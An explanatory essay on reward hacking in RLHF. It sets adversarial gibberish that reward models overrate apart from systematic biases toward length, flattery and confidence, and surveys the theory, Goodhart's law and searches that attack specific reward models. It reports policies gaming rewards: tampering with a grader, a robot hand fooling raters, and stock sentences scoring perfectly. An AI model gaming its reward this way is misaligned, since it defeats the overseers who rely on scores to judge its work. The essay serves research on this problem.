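# Adversarial inputs and systematic biases: two ways a learned objective fails

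## The two failures and how to tell them apart

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, most often language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good result, such as giving a helpful answer or writing a fair summary. Developers collect judgments, fit a scoring function to them, and then train the system to score well. This scoring function is a learned objective. It is always wrong about some outputs, and training for a higher score also pushes the system toward those outputs.

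A learned objective can fail in two ways. Training may find an adversarial input, which is a bizarre output, possibly not even language, that one particular scoring function rates far too high. Or training may make the system exploit a systematic bias, which is a broad misjudgment in the scoring, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Researchers call both reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score should measure. The difference matters in practice because a repair that removes the bizarre outputs can leave the flattery unchanged.

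### From comparisons to a score

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) splits RLHF into three processes. Raters (people, or an AI system standing in for them) give feedback on outputs, developers fit a reward model to that feedback, and an optimizer adjusts the policy, which is the system being trained, so that its outputs score well.

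Raters usually give feedback by reading a prompt and two responses and picking the better response. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, calls such data a proxy signal because it stands in for preferences that nobody can state precisely enough to optimize. Much of the appeal of comparisons is their speed. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers judging AI-written legal work took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a comparison and 4.7 minutes to score one document against a written rubric. Comparisons are also noisy. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers in 66.2% of cases, though they were mostly reading different versions of the documents, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the texts. Protocols also vary. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed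 raters two outputs at a time but asked them to score each from 1 to 5, and averaged four scores per output.

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To fit it to comparisons, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. When the two scores are equal, the model predicts an even split among raters. When A's score is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% will choose A, and when A's score is higher by 3, it predicts 95%. Fitting means adjusting the network until these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

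The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predictions. A score of 40 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. The comparisons constrain the network only on the kind of text that raters read, so its scores for text unlike that are extrapolations.

Next comes the policy. Developers start from an existing language model, the reference model, and run reinforcement learning on a copy of it: the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training shifts probability toward the ones that scored well. To keep the policy from wandering too far from ordinary text, developers usually add a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure compares two probability distributions). The policy then maximizes the average of

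r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy's probability of giving that response and π_ref the reference model's. The constant β sets how much the policy pays for making a response likelier than the reference model does. This objective has an exact best solution, which reweights the reference model's own outputs according to their scores.

Best-of-n is a simpler way to use a reward model and involves no further training. It draws n responses from the same model and keeps the one with the highest score. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that best-of-n moves outputs a much shorter KL distance from the reference model than reinforcement learning typically does. Still, both methods select for the score, and selecting too hard leads to overoptimization, in which true quality first improves and then declines while the score keeps rising. Several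 kinds of error could be responsible: the reward model may be unable to represent the raters' preferences, it may have overfitted a limited set of comparisons, or the policy training may itself go wrong. Lambert says that which of these errors cause the failures seen in practice is an open research question.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mont Blanc. A hypothetical reward model gives a score of 15 to a one-line response with the correct answer, about 84 °C.

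Now suppose that a long search turns up this response: "Tuesday;; null null merci )) Tuesday;; null 7 7". The reward model gives it 40. No rater would choose it over anything, but no rater ever compared text like it, so nothing in the fitting kept down the high score it gets from an accident of this network's weights. The response is an adversarial input, here meaning an output that scores far above its worth because of a narrow quirk of a particular reward model, and that usually looks wrong to a rater. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to find such strings. They draw much the same contrast with the better-known failures, observing that a long and flattering response may seem more thorough "even to a careful human reader."

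The padded answer instead shows a systematic bias, an error that follows a describable feature and recurs across many prompts and responses. The answer has four paragraphs with headings. It calls the user's question fascinating, explains air pressure at length, and then confidently states that water boils at 100 °C everywhere because a boiling point is a fixed property of a substance. The text is fluent, and the reward model gives it 17, slightly more than the correct answer. The error follows the answer's length, confidence and flattery, and the same features will raise the scores of wrong answers about tax law or bread.

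Some reward hacking involves no learned judgment, as when a policy overwrites the function that grades its code. *RH-Detect* (2026) classes this as reward tampering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates exploiting learned rewards from exploiting test suites and from manipulating the software around those suites. The last two are left out here because they exploit a program rather than a learned objective.

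### Where an error comes from, and how wide it is

The total error in a score splits into two parts:

total error = (reward model − rater) + (rater − true worth)

The first bracketed term is model error, the gap between the score and the judgment the raters would give. The other is rater error, the gap between that judgment and the output's true worth. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the sum properly applies to the differences between two responses in score, rater judgment and true worth, all measured on the reward model's scale.

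The reward model puts the nonsense string 25 ahead of the one-line correct answer. If raters would put the string 10 behind, and that is also where it belongs, the model error is 35 and the rater error is zero. The reward model puts the padded answer 2 ahead of the one-line answer. If raters, who have not checked the physics, would put it 1.5 ahead when it deserves to be 3 behind, the model error is 0.5 and the rater error is 4.5. The total error is much smaller than for the string, but a better reward model would remove at most 0.5 of it, because even a perfect imitation of these raters would favour the padded answer.

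Researchers can measure model error and rater error separately, up to a point. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate a single feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and showed the same pairs to models and people. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. This measures model error, because the human majority serves as the standard whether or not it is right. Rater error is harder to measure because someone has to establish the truth. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 outputs for each type of error themselves and compared the results with what crowdworkers had marked. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks are not a strictly unbiased standard, and the same caution applies to any attempt to measure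 true worth.

It is tempting to stop here and say that adversarial inputs are model error and systematic biases are rater error. The invented examples encourage that reading, and it is wrong. The source of an error and its width are separate questions, and all four combinations occur:

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Model error** | A meaningless string that one reward model scores far above good answers | A reward model that scores jargon or vagueness well above what raters think of it |
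| **Rater error** | A robot hand that seems, from one camera angle, to be grasping an object | Raters who overlook factual errors when the tone is confident |

The robot hand comes from an experiment that Casper and colleagues describe. Raters watched two-dimensional renderings of a simulated hand and judged how well it grasped an object in three dimensions. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked to them like reaching for it. People can therefore also be fooled by narrow tricks. This one depended on the viewpoint, and a second camera would have exposed it. It is not an adversarial input as defined above, because the reward model may have reproduced the raters' judgments accurately.

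A slight bias in the comparison data can cause broad errors in the model. In a sample of the data behind several widely used reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at pairs where only one response contained jargon, and found that annotators had chosen that response only 54.4% of the time. Yet on the rewritten pairs that tested jargon, the reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time. A network can easily learn a feature that weakly predicts the raters' choices, and it can end up relying on that feature far more than the raters did.

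A length bias can come from either the raters or the reward model. In the legal study, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker document in each of 300 pairs to reverse which one was longer. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better work was associated with length, but caution that this need not be a bias, since good legal analysis often takes more words to cover the edge cases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that an older reward model scored padded answers higher, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data against length, scored them lower. Model error can therefore partly cancel rater error, so a reward model that looks unbiased overall may contain both.

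### Four tests

Given a high-scoring output that seems undeserving, four questions help to place it.

If a rater shown the output would reject it, the reward model has failed to match the human judgments it should imitate, and the fault is model error. Rejection doesn't show whether that error is narrow or broad. For example, people may reject jargon that a reward model scores highly, and jargon is a broad feature. Acceptance is weaker evidence than it seems, because the output may be good or the rater may have missed what is wrong with it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A rater's approval is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked the facts.

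One test is whether separately trained reward models also overrate the response, since an accident in one network's weights should not reappear in another's. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack based on this idea. It trains an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores high and other reward models do not, and treats the disagreement as the sign of an adversarial input. Agreement is harder to interpret, because reward models that learned from the same comparisons can share biases, and all four that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined came from a single collection. A stricter test would use reward models trained on different comparisons from different raters. Even that would not expose a bias that most judges share, and *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which reviews the evidence on ratings, reports that human and model judges share several.

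One way to tell the two failures apart is to check whether the high score survives a paraphrase and a change of prompt. A padded answer is still padded after rewording, so its score should survive. The gibberish strings look far more brittle. Zhang and colleagues cut short the strings from one of their attacks and scored what was left. The average score stayed below that of ordinary GPT-5 answers up to 1,792 tokens (words or pieces of words), then jumped from about 7 to above 30 between 1,792 and the full 2,048. They did not try rewording, and it is not obvious what a paraphrase of gibberish would be; swapping or dropping a few tokens is probably the nearest thing. To test a change of prompt, the same string should be scored on a new prompt. Their trained attacker wrote high-scoring strings for prompts outside its training data, which shows that its method carries over from one prompt to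 the next, but not that a given string does.

Ordinary training is more likely to find an error if the reference model already produces such outputs at a noticeable rate, though that rate is less useful for identifying the kind of error. Suppose the reference model pads one answer in twenty. Then best-of-16 will have a padded answer to choose from 56% of the time, and a policy that learns to pad every answer incurs a KL penalty of about 3β. If the reference model writes a certain string once in a trillion responses, best-of-16 will in practice never sample it, and the penalty for making it the standard reply is nearly 28β. A high enough score could outweigh that penalty, but the policy has to sample the string first. Zhang and colleagues turned off the KL penalty for their search.

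The Mont Blanc string is a clear case of an adversarial input because raters reject it, other reward models do not overrate it, its score collapses under small changes, and the reference model never writes it. The padded answer is the opposite on all four counts. Real cases are often less clear. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which adding the word "Solution", or just a colon, made language models acting as judges give high marks regardless of the answer's quality. No careful person would be fooled by this, so it is model error, and it looks like an attack. But anyone can describe the trick in a sentence, and it does not depend on the particular answer, which makes it more like the reward models' bias toward jargon than like the Mont Blanc string.

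## What optimization does to each failure, in theory

The best solution to the KL-penalized objective, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write it, is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The best policy gives each response its probability under the reference model, multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. A response's final probability therefore depends on how likely it was at the start and on how far its score exceeds the others. Systematic biases and adversarial inputs usually differ in both.

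### A worked example

Suppose that for some prompt the reference model writes a plain answer with probability 0.7 and a padded one with probability 0.3, and that the reward model scores padded answers 1 point higher. Suppose also that one nonsense string has a probability of 10⁻¹² and scores 30 points above a plain answer.

At β = 2, the padded answers get a weight of 0.3 × e^0.5, about 0.49. The plain answers keep 0.7, and the string gets 10⁻¹² × e^15, about 0.000003. After division by the total, padding has risen from 30% to 41% and the string has about 0.0003%. At β = 1, padding's weight is 0.82 and the string's is 10.7, so the string takes 88% of the probability. These are the shares for a range of penalties:

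| β | Plain answers | Padded answers | Nonsense string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.5% | 35.5% | 0.0000002% |
| 2 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 0.0003% |
| 1.5 | 54.5% | 45.5% | 0.04% |
| 1.2 | 47.9% | 47.2% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 5.7% | 6.7% | 87.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% |

Padding increases gradually, starting with even slight optimization pressure. Its share drops sharply at the bottom of the table only because the string displaces the other responses. Without the string, padding's share would be 54% at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.5. The string is practically absent until β falls to nearly 1, and then it comes to dominate almost at once. A developer who read a thousand responses at β = 2 would notice the padding but almost certainly never see the string.

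The takeover point is easy to estimate. Making the string the standard reply costs about 27.6β and gains 30 points, so the gain exceeds the cost once β drops below about 1.09. (The exact crossover is nearer 1.07, because the padded answers have gained weight too.)

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. Doubling the scores at β = 2 would therefore take the string from 0.0003% to 88%. The reward model would still rank every pair of responses the same way, so a benchmark that only counts how often it picks the better response could not detect the change.

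### What training can reach

The formula gives the optimal policy, but training may not find it. A policy that starts from the reference model would need about 10¹² samples to produce the string once, so a run that samples ten million responses has roughly a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it. Until the string is sampled, its score can't affect training. At β = 1, such a run would most likely settle near the 54% padding that the formula gives when the string is left out.

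That changes if intermediate outputs lead to the string. Suppose the first half has a probability of one in a million and already scores a few points above a plain answer. The policy will probably produce that half during the run, and training will make it common. If the second half then has a probability of one in a million given the first, the policy can find it too, so the whole string takes two searches of about a million draws each instead of one search of a trillion.

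How often reward models have such a path is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues' truncated gibberish scored low, which suggests that partial strings may receive very little reward. But their attacker still reached the full strings, so such paths exist, at least when no penalty keeps the policy near ordinary text.

Best-of-n has a limit that Beirami and colleagues could prove. The KL divergence between its outputs and the reference model's satisfies

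KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1000 this comes to 5.9 nats, the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which researchers had often treated as exact, is only an upper bound and that the true KL can be far lower. In their counterexample, two outputs are equally likely and the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. The same is true of padding. If the scores only separated padded answers from plain ones, the KL could not exceed log(1/0.3), about 1.2, yet best-of-4 would return a padded answer 76% of the time and best-of-16 99.7%.

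Best-of-n amplifies the string much less. It can multiply the probability of any response by at most n, which follows from the exact probabilities that Beirami and colleagues derive. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of other divergences for best-of-n, and the extreme member of that family gives the same ceiling. Best-of-1000 would therefore return the string at most once in a billion prompts. Whether the string scores 30 or 30,000 points above a plain answer makes no difference, because best-of-n uses only the ranking.

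A policy trained with reinforcement learning has no such cap. At the same KL divergence of 5.9 nats, it could write the string in about 23% of its responses. KL divergence alone is therefore a poor guide to which failure has occurred.

### When the penalty gives no protection

In the example, a large enough β kept the string out. But Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for some reward models, staying close to the reference model guarantees nothing. The title refers to economist Charles Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

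Kwa and colleagues treat the score as true worth plus an error, and ask how often the reference model's outputs have very large errors. That depends on how heavy the tail of the error distribution is. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if the chance that X exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(st) · P(X > t) goes to infinity for every s > 0. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

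The proof works by making jackpots rarer and larger. Choose a high score t, and shift the policy so that it exceeds t with probability c/t. The average score then rises by about c or more, because a score of at least t now turns up c/t of the time. The cost in KL is roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(score > t) )

With c = 10 and a power law where P(score > t) = 1/t³, the policy scores above t = 1,000 in 1% of its responses, at a KL divergence of about 0.16 nats. At t = 100,000, it does so once in 10,000 responses, which gives the same gain at a KL divergence of only 0.0025 nats. With an exponential tail, where P(score > t) = e^(−t), the KL divergence is about 10 nats in both cases.

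If the tail is heavy, some policies have an average score as high as you like and a KL from the reference model as close to zero as you like. If true worth is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference model can be no better than it. But Kwa and colleagues also prove that when the error is light-tailed and independent of true worth, and worth has no upper limit, the best policy's true worth grows without bound as β shrinks. The problem can also arise without a KL penalty. If you keep only outputs that score above a threshold, and the error is independent of worth and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average worth of the outputs you keep falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises.

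This proof shows that the outcome is possible but doesn't predict that it will happen. Kwa and colleagues say that depends on training dynamics, and they think reward and KL are more likely to grow together than KL is to go to zero. They are more worried about setups that hold KL at a fixed target. They argue that in these setups, a policy that already gets a huge reward from rare hacks gains more by making the hacks more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

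The theorem also requires a heavy tail, meaning a supply of ever higher-scoring outputs whose probabilities fall only slowly, and a single nonsense string doesn't provide one. Whether real reward models have such a tail can be measured, at least roughly. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores on Llama's texts looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores on random tokens. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

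They then searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored only a couple of points above Llama's average, and its probability under Llama was about one in 10^580, far lower than the one in a trillion assumed earlier. Using it for 1% of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average score by less than 0.03. By the takeover rule from the worked example, such a string would become the standard reply only if β fell to about 0.002 or lower on Starling's scale.

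*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that widely used open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were built for, and heavy tails had to be added artificially for its experiments. Neither this result nor the earlier one rules out a heavy tail somewhere. Kwa and colleagues say that a stronger search might find one, and the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found for a different reward model shows that stronger searches do find more extreme scores. But the theorem also depends on how probable such text is under a reference model, which the scores don't show.

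### Light tails are not enough

The reassuring theorem also assumes that the error is independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate this assumption, which is the one a systematic bias breaks most easily. If length were unrelated to quality, a reward model with a length bias would still push the policy toward good answers, though they would be too long. Quality suffers when the rewarded feature trades off against it, as when a policy sounds confident about things it has got wrong.

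In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that worth and error are independent. They first treat the two as correlated normal variables, with worth varying more than error. In this case, which they call benign, selecting for a higher score still raises true worth without limit, even though the correlation between score and worth fades to zero among the top scorers.

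That result covers only jointly normal variables, so it does not show that light tails are safe in general. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. True quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the reward model scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly. On middling outputs, those within 1 of the average, its errors average zero and have variance 4. Every tail is light and the reward model is unbiased at each level of quality. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling outputs that the reward model happened to overrate, so selecting harder stops improving quality. A reward model prone to overrating fluent, mediocre answers would behave rather like this.

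Heavy tails also do more harm when the error depends on true worth. If the error is independent, selection under a heavy tail returns true worth to its average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed error whose large values tend to fall on the worst outputs, and selection then drives true worth to its minimum. Oddly, true worth falls faster when the tail in their construction is lighter. An earlier analysis, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), found that when the error's power-law tail is heavier than the goal's, higher scores go with lower worth among the top scorers.

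The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, yet other researchers had measured overoptimization. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is again dependence, but the other researchers' reward models may instead have had heavier tails.

### Where Goodhart's law fits

Writers on AI often sort these problems with a scheme from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, and its vocabulary invites a confusion. The scheme has four variants:

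- **Regressional.** The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. No imperfect measure avoids this.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was designed for.
- **Causal.** Acting on the measure changes it without changing the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades instead of teaching.
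- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure. In the standard (and possibly apocryphal) story, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

Adversarial inputs are mostly cases of extremal Goodhart. The nonsense string scores well because it is far from any text that raters compared, and this can happen without a second agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as a sharp change in behaviour as a system is scaled up, which makes it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. The bottom rows of the table above show a similar sharp change.

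Systematic biases fit the "causal" and "regressional" types better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as its example of the causal type. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then add words without adding information. According to the paper, this should look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments. Raters may also like length for its own sake, which this account leaves out. In that case, the measure partly reflected length from the start.

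Manheim and Garrabrant use "adversarial" in a sense that can apply to both failures. In their cobra case, a regulator gives an agent an incentive to raise a measure, and the agent finds a cause of the measure that the regulator overlooked. If a policy counts as such an agent, padding and flattery fit this description at least as well as gibberish does. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reserves the term for policies that actively manipulate the reward model, and describes the models it studied as too weak to do so.

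### Are they one failure after all?

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that there are two failures. The formula uses only a response's starting probability and its score, and both vary continuously. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 and a 5-point advantage falls between padding and the string. The suddenness of the takeover also differs only in degree. The probability of each follows an S-shaped curve as 1/β increases, and the string's curve is about thirty times steeper because its advantage is thirty times larger.

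Research on image classifiers strengthens this objection. In that field, an adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that such changes exploit real patterns in the data. These patterns predict the right label, but people can't see them and a tiny change can reverse them.

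In their main experiment, they altered photographs slightly so that a trained classifier assigned each one to a different class, chosen at random, and then relabelled each photograph with that class. To a person, the photographs simply looked mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat" or a ship marked "frog". They trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained normally and 10% for guessing, so the invisible changes must have carried real information about the classes.

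This would also explain why adversarial examples often transfer from one classifier to another, since classifiers trained on similar data learn similar invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on such relabelled images, and the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original attacks.

If reward models work this way, the gibberish may consist of patterns that predict raters' choices in ordinary text, concentrated to an extreme degree. An adversarial input would then be a systematic bias that nobody can put into words. Separately trained reward models would also score it too highly, which would undermine one of the four tests given earlier.

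The evidence from images is mixed, though. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that neither transfer between classifiers nor teach a new classifier anything useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that in one version at least 23.5 percentage points of the surprising 88% accuracy could come from faint traces of ordinary visible features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the invisible patterns are largely useless to networks trained by other methods, such as learning without labels, so they look more like shortcuts tied to one way of training. By contrast, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the invisible patterns rest on the same underlying structure as the visible ones.

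The objection is also stronger for images than for reward models. An altered photograph of a dog is still very close to the photographs that the classifier learned from, while a page of gibberish is very different from the text that raters compared. A pattern can predict raters' choices well among ordinary answers but be useless for predicting their choices among strings that no person would write.

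So the objection succeeds against a sharp boundary, but it is much weaker against the practical use of the distinction, because even on a continuum an error's position determines whether training will sample it and how much warning a developer gets. The objection also suggests an experiment. Researchers could take pairs of ordinary answers that raters would judge equal, insert fragments of high-scoring gibberish into one answer of each pair, and label that answer the winner. They would then train a new reward model on only those pairs. If the model could predict real raters' choices between ordinary answers, the gibberish would contain something that raters respond to. If it did no better than chance, that would favour Nakkiran's view that some of these inputs are simply bugs.

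## Deliberate searches for nonsense that scores well

The nonsense string in the worked example was invented. Zhang and colleagues searched for real ones using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. According to the summary in Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, this benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks the intended best response above the alternatives, on prompts about factuality, maths, safety and other areas. To build the model, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million comparisons, kept 26 million after checks by people and language models, and fitted the network with the Bradley-Terry formula alone (*Skywork-Reward-V2*). In a comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026), it still has the highest RewardBench 2 score, 84.1, of the listed reward models that output a single number. If careful data were enough to eliminate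 adversarial inputs, this model should have had very few.

### The search and what it found

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attacker, on 10,000 prompts from real user conversations. The attacker's only feedback was the target's score, and the method needed no access to the target's weights. Two things set the search apart from ordinary policy training. One was a fixed substitution that swapped the attacker's tokens for others before the reward model read them. Fluent writing therefore reached the reward model as gibberish, and the attacker had to learn which writing would turn into gibberish that scored well. The other was the missing KL penalty. (An earlier search, in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), kept to readable text.)

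They ran two searches against each of two reward models, with a different substitution each time, here called A and B. They then tested each attacker on 100 new prompts with eight responses per prompt, and compared every response with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The table gives average scores, with the share of responses that beat GPT-5's answer in brackets:

| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
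|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Search A | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Search B | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

Search B's gibberish scored an average of 26.3 points above GPT-5's answers on the Llama-based model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to raters preferring the GPT-5 answer about four times in a trillion. Zhang and colleagues collected no human ratings, but the responses they print are repeated fragments of several languages mixed with bits of computer code, so the prediction is clearly wrong. For a typical prompt, the worst of search B's eight responses scored less than 2 points below the best, so a few lucky outputs don't explain the high average.

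The Qwen-based model, from the same series, has a lower RewardBench 2 score of 78.2. Its gaps were smaller, at 8.7 and 6.7 points, but still large enough for the formula to predict that more than 99.8% of raters would choose the gibberish. The gibberish won by a wider margin on the model with the better benchmark score. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but it's easy to see why the benchmark would miss the problem. Liu and colleagues describe its items as extremely difficult and say that some require a reward model to tell highly similar responses apart. A reward model can get very good at that without ever scoring anything like gibberish.

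On the Qwen-based model, search B lost 57 of 800 comparisons. Of those losses, 48 came from six prompts on which all eight of its responses lost. On each of the other 94 prompts, at least one response won. GPT-5's answers to the six prompts may have scored unusually high, since its scores vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

The two searches against the Llama-based model also differ by 10 points, so search A missed strings that score much higher than the ones it found. A search like this gives only a lower bound on how badly a reward model can go wrong.

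### What the random tokens rule out

The reward model correctly gives most nonsense a low score, and the high-scoring nonsense had to be searched for. The random-token baseline rules out the explanation that the model learned nothing about text unlike its training data and happens to overrate it. Zhang and colleagues scored strings of 2,048 tokens picked at random, which are about as unfamiliar as text can be. On the Llama-based model, these averaged 21 points below GPT-5's answers, and none beat the GPT-5 answer to its prompt. The attacker's output before training, once scrambled by search B's substitution, scored even lower, at −18.15.

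However, high-scoring gibberish can be practically absent from random samples and still be plentiful enough for a search to find. For a typical prompt, the best and worst of eight random strings were only 1.8 points apart, which would imply a standard deviation of about 0.64 if the scores were normally distributed. GPT-5's average would then be about 33 standard deviations above the random average, and roughly one random string in 10^230 would reach it. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^10,240 different strings of 2,048 tokens, so something like 10^10,000 of them would still score as well as GPT-5. These exponents are unreliable, because eight samples per prompt are far too few to estimate a tail that far out. The estimate only shows that the two results are compatible.

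The kind of reinforcement learning used here compares each response with the others for the same prompt, so the attacker can improve without an early success, as long as some responses score less badly than others. In search B, the average score rose from −18.15 to 43.78, passing GPT-5's average along the way.

That may still be consistent with the earlier truncation results, in which search A's responses scored poorly until they were nearly complete. The search scored only finished responses, so it didn't favour strings with good beginnings. It probably moved through a series of complete responses, each scoring slightly higher than the last, rather than gradually extending a single string.

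The same results count against length bias as the explanation. If the reward model simply rewarded length, the score should have climbed steadily as the pieces grew, but it rose and fell for most of the way. The random strings, which were as long as the longest responses, also should not have scored below zero.

### From a search to ordinary training

A search can use scores alone, without privileged access to the network, to find nonsense that scores well. This matters because ordinary policy training also works from scores.

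This does not show that ordinary training would also end in gibberish. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers, which may already score well. To get from those answers to gibberish that scores 43 points, it would have to pass through a lot of broken text, and the broken text that Zhang and colleagues scored without any search averaged −3 and −18. A policy that follows the score would probably return to readable answers as soon as its text began to break down. The attacker avoided this problem because the substitution made everything it wrote gibberish from the start.

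Suppose the reference model gave each token of a 2,048-token string a probability of one in 100 on average. Making that string the standard reply would add about 26 points to the score compared with a GPT-5 answer, but it would also incur a KL penalty of about 9,400β, so it would improve the overall objective only if β were below about 0.003. The actual penalty could be lower, since repeated fragments are easy to predict after the first few, but it would have to be about 360 times lower for the string to improve the objective at β = 1.

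A control run would help separate these two explanations. Researchers could train an ordinary policy against the same reward model, on the same prompts, with no penalty and no substitution. If its output stayed readable, the attacker's unusual starting point would mostly explain the gibberish. If it drifted into gibberish too, that would mean the penalty normally prevents this. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a run. They also don't report using one reward model to score the strings found with the other, which would be an easy way to check whether the quirks are specific to a single network.

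The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), which used both a token search and reinforcement learning against process reward models, which score a solution step by step. The search could use the network's gradients, an advantage over Zhang and colleagues' attacker. It looked for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to competition math problems.

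On the smallest model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The same tokens also raised the scores of flawed solutions to eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924, so one fixed string can work on many prompts, which Zhang and colleagues did not test. The string wasn't especially fragile either, since the high-scoring region around it was 2.2 times as large as the region around random tokens by Tiwari and colleagues' measure. This counts against the idea that adversarial inputs always stop working after small changes, but only weakly, because the sample is tiny and the result comes from one model.

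The search was much less effective on the other two models. It raised the score from a 7B version of the Skywork model from 0.287 to 0.352 at best, and the added tokens lowered the average score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy on the scores of the first and last of these models. Against the 1.5B Skywork model, the policy did not end up writing token strings, even though the search had shown that they could score 0.95. It wrote elaborate, wrong solutions. These scored above 0.8 while accuracy never got past 4%. Tiwari and colleagues also had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, against 0.246 for the policy before training. By that measure 43% of the gain came from style. (The rest was not correct reasoning either, given the accuracy.)

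Nonsense that the Qwen model scored highly had been hard to find by deliberate search, but ordinary training produced it faster. Within 100 steps, the policy had a perfect score and zero accuracy because it answered every problem with the same stock opening sentence and no mathematics.

These problems were hard for a 1.5B policy, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce, and a stronger policy might have been less likely to cheat. Still, in both cases the search was a poor guide to what training would exploit. In one case, the search found high-scoring nonsense but training led to a different exploit. In the other, training led to an exploit even though the search had found none.

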